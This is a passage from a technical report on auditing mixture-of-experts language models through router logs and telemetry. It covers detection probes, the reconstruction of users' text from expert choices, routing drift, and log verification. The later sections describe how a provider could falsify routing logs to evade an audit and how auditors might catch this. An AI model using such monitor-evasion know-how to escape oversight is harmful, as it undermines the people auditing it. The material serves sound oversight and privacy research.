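The logits of nine layers, 1,152 numbers in total, did as well as the best hidden state, which has 2,048. Hidden states from the same nine layers, compressed to 1,152 numbers, scored 0.657, so drawing on several layers didn't give the logits an unfair advantage.

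Probes on router logits also outperformed probes on the text. For whole segments, with the same neighbouring context, a probe on the logits scored 0.709. One on the model's input embeddings, which represent each token before any layer has processed it, scored 0.624, and one on word frequencies scored 0.566. These text baselines are fairly weak, because a small language model trained on the labels would probably do better than word counts. Still, RouteScan lacks this kind of comparison, and the results show that router logits can carry information that isn't obvious from the vocabulary.

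An auditor with telemetry shouldn't expect results this good, because telemetry doesn't include the logits and probes do noticeably worse with only the selected experts. Wang, Fayyaz and Peng used the share of tokens that went to each expert in four layers, and got an F1 of 0.701 on new problems from the same dataset and 0.561 on other subjects. Their measure is close to RouteScan's, although they counted within one segment at a time.

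For harmful requests, the nearest equivalent is Yang and colleagues' study of image-and-text models, in which a probe on router logits did about as well as one on the final hidden states. This suggests that routing can match hidden states as a signal of harm when the auditor has the full router scores, but not that it is better. A provider that can log these scores can usually read hidden states too.

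Results are more mixed for detectors of false answers. Fonseca and colleagues found that on OLMoE, a simple score computed from hidden states had an AUROC of 0.817, while the best single signal specific to MoE models reached 0.693. On Gemma 4, the hidden-state score reached 0.722 and the entropy of expert use reached 0.884. An auditor couldn't have known in advance which signal would work better. Combining all the signals worked best on both models but made generation take about three times as long, whereas the standard signals alone added less than 10%.

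### When an improvement is not information

Liang, Yue and colleagues (2026) show in *Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* that adding routing data to a detector can raise its score even when the data contains nothing the other signals lack. They studied probes that predict whether an image classifier's answer is correct, and only a few of the classifiers were MoE models.

The researchers replaced the real record of correct and incorrect answers with random labels that depended only on the classifier's confidence, so routing couldn't add any information about the labels. Small neural-network probes with access to routing still beat probes given only confidence in 308 of 600 tests.

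The false gains arose because the software kept the version of each probe with the best accuracy on validation data, while the tests scored the quality of the probabilities. The confidence-only probes reached their best accuracy early, when their probabilities were still poor, which made them an artificially weak baseline. Replacing routing with random noise produced the same false gains. When Liang, Yue and colleagues chose the version with the best probabilities, the false gains disappeared, but the corrected comparison missed weak signals that they had planted.

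Linear probes showed no false gains in this test, which is mildly reassuring about RouteScan, but they can show them in other cases. For example, if errors are more common when a score is either very low or very high, a linear probe on the score alone finds nothing. Adding the square of the score then helps a great deal, even though the square contains no new information. Small advantages, such as the 0.011 by which Fonseca and colleagues' detector beat its rival on Gemma 4, are worth checking against a version that replaces the routing signals with random numbers.

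### Router confidence and unfamiliar input

A simpler use of routing is to look for unusual input of any kind. Router confidence, the highest probability the router gives any expert, falls on shuffled or reversed text. Wang and colleagues, who derived the bound on router scores, attribute this to training, which aligns the router with the directions along which ordinary hidden states lie. The hidden states of scrambled text lie less along those directions, so the experts' scores are closer together. With three experts, for example, shrinking the scores from (2, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0) lowers the confidence from 0.79 to 0.58.

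Scrambled text is an easy case. Li tested whether the entropy of expert selection, which is high when confidence is low, could identify questions unlike those a model had been tuned on. The AUROC was 0.61 for other science questions and 0.68 for law and medicine. Replacing the router with one that learns its own uncertainty raised the law and medicine figures to 0.83 and 0.84 but left the closest set of science questions at about 0.61. *Variational Routing* (2026) makes a similar comparison on another model, Granite-MoE, and also reports better detection with learned uncertainty.

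Low router confidence is weak evidence of harm. The router may be fully confident on a plainly worded request for a weapon, because the request is in ordinary English. Some disguised requests could lower its confidence, but so could poetry, rare languages and badly scanned documents. Low confidence is more useful as a warning that another detector may be unreliable on an input because the input differs from anything in that detector's training data.

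### What the counts reveal about users

The case for RouteScan depends on its telemetry revealing little else about the user. To test this, Lv and colleagues turned synthetic clinical notes into medical questions containing invented names, dates and conditions, and trained a model to reconstruct each question from its telemetry.

The reconstructions were poor. Their word overlap with the originals (token F1) was 0.16, which two medical questions can reach by chance. None recovered an exact name, date, age, clinical value or condition. A language model checked 54 of them for paraphrased facts and also found none, but a sample that small can't rule out leaks in about 5% of cases.

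Classifiers that predicted a single attribute did slightly better. On types of scenario that were absent from training, the AUROC stayed at 0.746 for cancer but fell below 0.45 for the other two attributes, whether a condition was recent and whether it was severe. Both had seemed predictable before this test. When the cancer classifier was at least 90% confident that a question concerned cancer, it was right 52% of the time, while 31% of all questions concerned cancer.

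That is a weak signal, but a stronger attack might still succeed. The cancer classifier and RouteScan work in much the same way, learning from labelled examples to pick out one kind of request from expert counts. A regulator who can train a classifier to find harmful requests can try to train another to find questions about abortion or a political party, and users should take that risk more seriously the better telemetry works at finding harmful requests. Logs of the experts used for each token reveal far more than counts do, and Nuriyev and Kulp could reconstruct much of the text from them.

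## The cost, privacy and reliability of routing logs

A routing log for one token of gpt-oss-20b can fit in 60 bytes. The model makes 96 choices per token, and each takes 5 bits, enough to identify one of a layer's 32 experts. The hidden states that the routers receive as input contain 2,880 numbers per layer at 2 bytes each, so they fill 138,240 bytes per token, about 2,300 times as much as the log.

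The text is smaller still. According to OpenAI's model card, the vocabulary has 201,088 tokens, so 18 bits are enough to name one. The table compares the records for an exchange of 1,000 tokens, with 2 bytes for each count, logit or hidden-state number:

| Record | Bytes per token | Whole exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Expert counts | – | 1.5 kB |
| Text, as token numbers | 2.25 | 2.3 kB |
| Expert identities | 60 | 60 kB |
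| All router logits | 1,536 | 1.5 MB |
| Hidden states, all layers | 138,240 | 138 MB |

A log of expert identities saves space only if the auditor would otherwise store logits or hidden states. An auditor who is allowed to keep the text can store it in less than a twentieth of the space the log takes and rerun the model to produce a log later, though the second run may not select exactly the same experts.

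Routing logs take more space for larger models. Kimi K3 makes 1,472 choices per token from 896 experts per layer. Each choice takes 10 bits to record, so each token takes 1,840 bytes. A service that processed a billion tokens a day would produce 1.8 terabytes of expert identities daily, compared with 60 gigabytes for gpt-oss-20b.

### Recording the choices

Some serving software can already record expert identities. vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, has an option for this, described in its documentation under *Routed Experts Replay*. The server returns an ID for every expert chosen for each token in each layer, with separate lists for the prompt and the answer. In the tested configurations, this lowered throughput by about 2%. It used about 14 MB of memory per GPU for a model with 40 layers and 22 experts chosen per token in each layer, and accuracy on a maths benchmark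 didn't change.

The option has gaps that matter more to an auditor than its cost:

- When a prompt begins with text that the server has recently processed, such as a system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation, vLLM reuses stored results and writes −1 in place of the expert numbers.
- If the server interrupts a request to make room for others, the routing recorded up to that point disappears. The response then has an empty field and no other warning.
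- The option doesn't yet work with pipeline parallelism, which spreads a model's layers over several groups of GPUs.
- The lists contain expert numbers but no router scores.

Developers can also use routing records to stabilize reinforcement learning. One program usually generates the answers and another updates the weights. Small numerical differences can make the two select different experts, so an update may change an expert that had no part in the answer. In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) record the experts chosen during generation and make the training program use the same ones. Several of their training runs collapsed without this step, but none did with it.

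Recording and replaying routing choices lowered Ma and colleagues' training throughput by 3.45% and used an extra 2.5 GB of ordinary memory per machine while the model generated text. *Relax* (2026), which presents another training system, reports an overhead of 32% in veRL, an existing framework, and 1.9% in its own system. Ma and colleagues also used veRL, so the overhead probably depends on the implementation and the workload. All these figures include replaying the choices during training, which an auditor doesn't need to do, so vLLM's 2% is the better guide to the overhead of an audit.

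RadixArk's *Miles v0.1* (2026) reports that replaying the records adds little overhead, but moving them adds much more. The records for a sequence of 32,000 tokens from a model with 60 layers and 8 choices per layer take up about 60 MB, because the system stores each expert number in 32 bits. Eight bits would be enough for a model with up to 256 experts and would cut this to 15 MB.

If a developer uses routing replay, the routing records an auditor wants may already exist for answers the model generated during training. But RadixArk makes replay optional and left it off in its largest reported run.

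### Recovering the text from expert choices

A log this small can still reveal the text because identifying a token takes only 18 bits. Nuriyev and Kulp give two upper limits on the information in one token's expert choices in gpt-oss-20b, and even the lower one, 206 bits, is more than ten times that amount.

To find out whether anyone could decode the choices in practice, Nuriyev and Kulp ran gpt-oss-20b on 100 million tokens of web text, cut into passages of 32 tokens. They trained two decoders to recover the tokens from the expert choices and tested them on 10 million tokens of other web text:

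| Decoder | Exact token | Token among its ten best guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, one token at a time | 63.1% | 84.3% |
| Transformer, all 32 tokens together | 91.2% | 94.8% |

The better decoder recovered about 29 of the 32 tokens in an average passage. It does better than the simpler one for two reasons. Attention carries information about earlier words into each token's routing, so one token's log contains clues about its neighbours. Ordinary language also makes some word sequences much more likely than others.

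Both decoders worked from unordered sets of experts, so removing the router weights or the ranking from a log would not protect the text. Deleting most of the layers might help, but Nuriyev and Kulp didn't test this. A single layer of gpt-oss-20b can carry at most 15 bits per token. That is slightly less than it takes to identify an arbitrary token, but a decoder that takes into account which words tend to follow each other needs fewer bits.

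The result is limited to short passages, access to all 24 layers, and decoders trained on logs from the same model that produced the test logs. An attacker with a provider's log of an open-weight model would usually meet the last two conditions, since anyone can run the model on known text to make training data. The length of real conversations is a bigger obstacle. If a long log were cut into 32-token pieces, the routing in a piece would depend on earlier text outside it, so accuracy would probably fall.

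Nuriyev and Kulp suggest defences such as adding randomness to the routing and periodically renumbering the experts. When they replaced part of the logs with random expert numbers, text reconstruction became less accurate but still worked. Both defences would also make a safety detector less accurate. An auditor could undo the renumbering with a key from the provider, but anyone with the key could also decode the text.

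*MoEcho*, by Ding and colleagues (2025), showed that hardware measurements can leak a model's routing even without a software log, and that the routing can reveal information about users' text. Nuriyev and Kulp conclude that providers should handle per-token expert choices as carefully as the text. By that standard, an auditor who isn't allowed to see the text shouldn't receive a per-token log either.

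### How much safer counts are

Expert counts for a whole request are safer than per-token logs, but how much safer depends on the request's length. For a request of one token, the counts and the per-token log are the same thing. For a request of $T$ tokens, each of gpt-oss-20b's 768 counts is a number from 0 to $T$, so the counts can hold at most

$$768 \log_2(T+1) \text{ bits}$$

while it takes about $17.6\,T$ bits to specify an arbitrary text of that length. At 32 tokens the counts could hold up to 3,900 bits and the text needs only 560. At 1,000 tokens they could hold 7,700 and the text needs 17,600. The two are equal at about 370 tokens. Beyond that length, some texts must share the same counts, so no decoder could recover every possible text. Real text is more predictable than an arbitrary string of tokens, so even a longer request isn't certain to be safe.

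Many requests are shorter than 370 tokens, so the limit doesn't protect them. Their privacy depends on how hard the counts are to decode. Lv and colleagues tried to reconstruct medical questions from GPU telemetry and recovered no exact details. Earlier attacks on per-token choices, which used logistic regression, also had limited success, but Nuriyev and Kulp reconstructed more by using a stronger decoder and far more training data. Reconstruction from counts could improve in the same way.

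A provider could reveal less by running the detector itself and giving the auditor only a score for each request or a weekly count of flagged requests. The auditor would then have to trust the provider's detector as well as its logs.

### The same weights can produce different logs

Routing varies between programs even when the model is the same. Ma and colleagues had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in one program, then ran the same text through another program with the same weights. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer.

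The same input can produce different routing logs because rounding can flip near ties between experts. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and the order can depend on the software, the GPU and the number of other requests the server is processing.

A fixed setup avoids the problem. In *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that repeated runs at a fixed precision gave results identical to the last bit. Production servers constantly change how they group requests, so an auditor shouldn't expect identical results from them unless the provider uses software designed to remove the variation.

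### Quantization

Providers often quantize a model, which means storing its weights with fewer bits to save memory. Sakthivel and colleagues compared the expert choices of three models before and after quantization on 100 exam-style prompts. Converting their figures to a share of all choices makes the models comparable:

| Model | Experts chosen per layer | Choices changed at 8 bits | Choices changed at 4 bits |
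|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6 of 64 | 2.5% | 7.8% |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 4.0% | 10.0% |

Quantizing Qwen3-30B-A3B to 4 bits changes about 38 of the 384 expert choices for an average token. The figures for DeepSeek-V2-Lite may be too low, because the software left its routers unquantized.

Even a small share of changed expert choices can alter the set of selected experts at many layers. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) reports that 4-bit compression changed this set for 40% to 57% of layer-token pairs in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, although the routers kept their original precision. A detector that looks for an exact set of experts would therefore be much more fragile than one that adds up evidence from many separate choices.

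In OLMoE, nearly all the changes involved the experts ranked eighth and ninth, on either side of the cut-off, and the top few hardly ever changed. Harsher compression doesn't seem to move experts far either. *EAC-MoE* (2025) reports that after 2-bit quantization of a DeepSeek model with 64 experts per layer, 95.9% of the experts that were no longer selected still ranked in the top 16.

These swaps do little harm to the model. When Sakthivel and colleagues forced the original OLMoE to use the 4-bit version's expert choices, it lost only 2.7% as much quality as the 4-bit version had. Keeping the routers at full precision cut the changes in routing by a fifth but made the model's predictions slightly worse. A provider who cares only about quality therefore has little reason to keep routing stable, and an auditor won't detect a shift in routing from the usual quality tests.

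OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow instructions with its expert weights stored at about 4 bits each. The compressed version is therefore the original model, and an auditor who converts it to higher precision for convenience might cause its routing to drift.

### Further training

Training can change routing much faster. For Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that about 10% of the experts used for the same answer changed after each reinforcement learning update. 4-bit quantization had roughly the same effect on a sister model. A training run has hundreds of updates or more. Some changes will reverse earlier ones, so the total can't be calculated by multiplying, but a detector built before such a run needs to be tested again afterwards.

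Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Router Prior Bias*, measure how much of the original routing survives training. For one token in one layer, if $S$ is the original set of $k$ experts and $S'$ the new one, the overlap is

$$\frac{|S \cap S'|}{k}$$

and they average this over tokens and layers. They also compare how busy each expert is overall. The two measures can disagree. Training with a load-balancing penalty preserved the overall use of the experts without preserving the choices for individual tokens. An auditor who checked only that each expert was about as busy as before could miss a large change.

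Developers can limit the drift. Lee and colleagues' method adds a bias during training that pulls each router towards the original model's routing. On Moonlight, the trained model scored 45.8% on maths, compared with 29.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.9% with a load-balancing penalty. A simpler method, which penalizes changes to the router's weights, performed about as well overall. Forcing the model to follow the original routing exactly lowered performance sharply. Stable routing therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy, although the gain over ordinary fine-tuning was less consistent on other models.

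Stable routing can also be misleading, because the experts' outputs may change while the routing stays nearly the same. *Preserving Long-Tailed Expert Information in Mixture-of-Experts Tuning* (2026) describes a fine-tuning method, ExpertCondenser, that barely changes the routing but changes the experts' outputs more than the methods it was compared with. After such training, a detector that recognizes harmful requests from routing logs could keep working, but a claim such as "this expert produces refusals" might no longer hold, even though the log looked the same.

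In the extreme case, a developer could replace an expert entirely without changing that layer's router. The routing choices in that layer would stay the same, and only later layers could show any sign of the replacement. Conversely, if a developer swaps the index numbers of two experts, along with their rows in the router, the model behaves exactly as before, but a detector that relies on those numbers gets the wrong inputs.

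How much detection suffers depends on the kind of drift. Swaps in both directions between nearly tied experts should mostly cancel out over a long prompt. If training moves a whole subject from one expert to another, the scores of all requests on that subject will shift together and may cross the detector's threshold. The work on drift measures changes in expert choice or loss of quality, not detection accuracy. An auditor would therefore have to measure the effect on detection directly, for example by rerunning a fixed set of labelled prompts after every change to the weights, precision or serving software.

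### Checking that a log is genuine

All of this depends on the log being a true record of the audited requests. Lv and colleagues assume that the provider cooperates with the audit, but a provider with something to hide could edit the records or submit records from other requests.

Simple arithmetic checks catch carelessly faked routing logs. Each token must have the right number of distinct experts in every layer, and the expert counts in a layer must add up to the number of tokens times the number of experts chosen per token. A provider can still easily make a false log that passes these checks.

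A stronger check is to rerun a random sample of requests and compare the routing. The auditor needs the model's weights and the text of the sampled requests, so a small share of users lose their privacy. The comparison would easily expose a log invented at random. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, two random sets of 8 experts out of 128 have an average of 0.5 experts in common, while genuine records from two different programs agree completely in about 90% of cases.

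A provider could still cheat more subtly within the remaining 10%. In the toy case with a topic and an intent, a harmful request changed the chosen expert for only 10% of tokens. A provider who altered just those entries would erase the signal and stay within a 10% allowance for rounding. The altered entries would also be near ties, like real rounding errors. But rounding errors should go in both directions about equally often, so changes that consistently made requests look safer would stand out over many samples. Rerunning the requests on the provider's own software and hardware would shrink the allowance.

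The sample also has to be large enough. If the provider falsifies a fraction $f$ of its logs and the auditor checks $n$ at random, the chance of finding at least one false log is

$$1-(1-f)^n$$

An auditor needs about 300 checks to have a 95% chance of catching a provider who falsifies 1% of its logs. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful and the provider falsifies only those logs, the auditor needs about 3,000. The provider must also commit to its logs before learning which ones the auditor will check, for example by handing over a cryptographic fingerprint of each log.

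If a provider hands over the genuine text and log of a harmless request in place of a harmful one, rerunning the request won't reveal the swap. Auditors could catch such swaps by sending their own requests through ordinary accounts and later asking for those logs. Because the auditors wrote the requests, this exposes no user's text. A provider could still evade the check by identifying the auditors' accounts and supplying the correct logs for them.

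The same comparison could reveal an undeclared change of model. Two programs running the same weights disagreed on about 10% of router decisions, while 4-bit compression changed 40% to 57% of them. If a log of a supposedly uncompressed model differed that much from the auditor's rerun, the provider would need to explain the difference.

### What outside evaluators can get

Evaluators who log routing in an open-weight model record only their own copy of the model running on their own prompts. These logs don't show what a company's customers ask or whether the company has changed the weights.

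The operator of a closed model decides whether to record routing data. In vLLM, the operator has to turn on recording when starting the server, so a customer can't enable it by changing a request. An evaluator who only sends prompts and reads answers gets no routing data unless the provider chooses to supply it. None of the routing research covered here describes a developer of a closed model giving such records to an outside evaluator in 2026 or earlier. RouteScan proposes that a provider give telemetry to a regulator, and Lv and colleagues tested this proposal on open models.

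Outside reviewers can also examine a developer's methods instead of its model's internals. When OpenAI tested whether someone could fine-tune gpt-oss-120b for dangerous uses, outside safety experts gave feedback on its testing methods. A routing audit would require more: continuing access to records from the deployed model, notice of every change to the weights or serving software, and either the weights or a way to have sampled requests rerun under supervision. An evaluator with that much access could usually read the hidden states too, so routing logs would be most useful to evaluators with less access. Those evaluators also have the hardest time checking that the logs are genuine.
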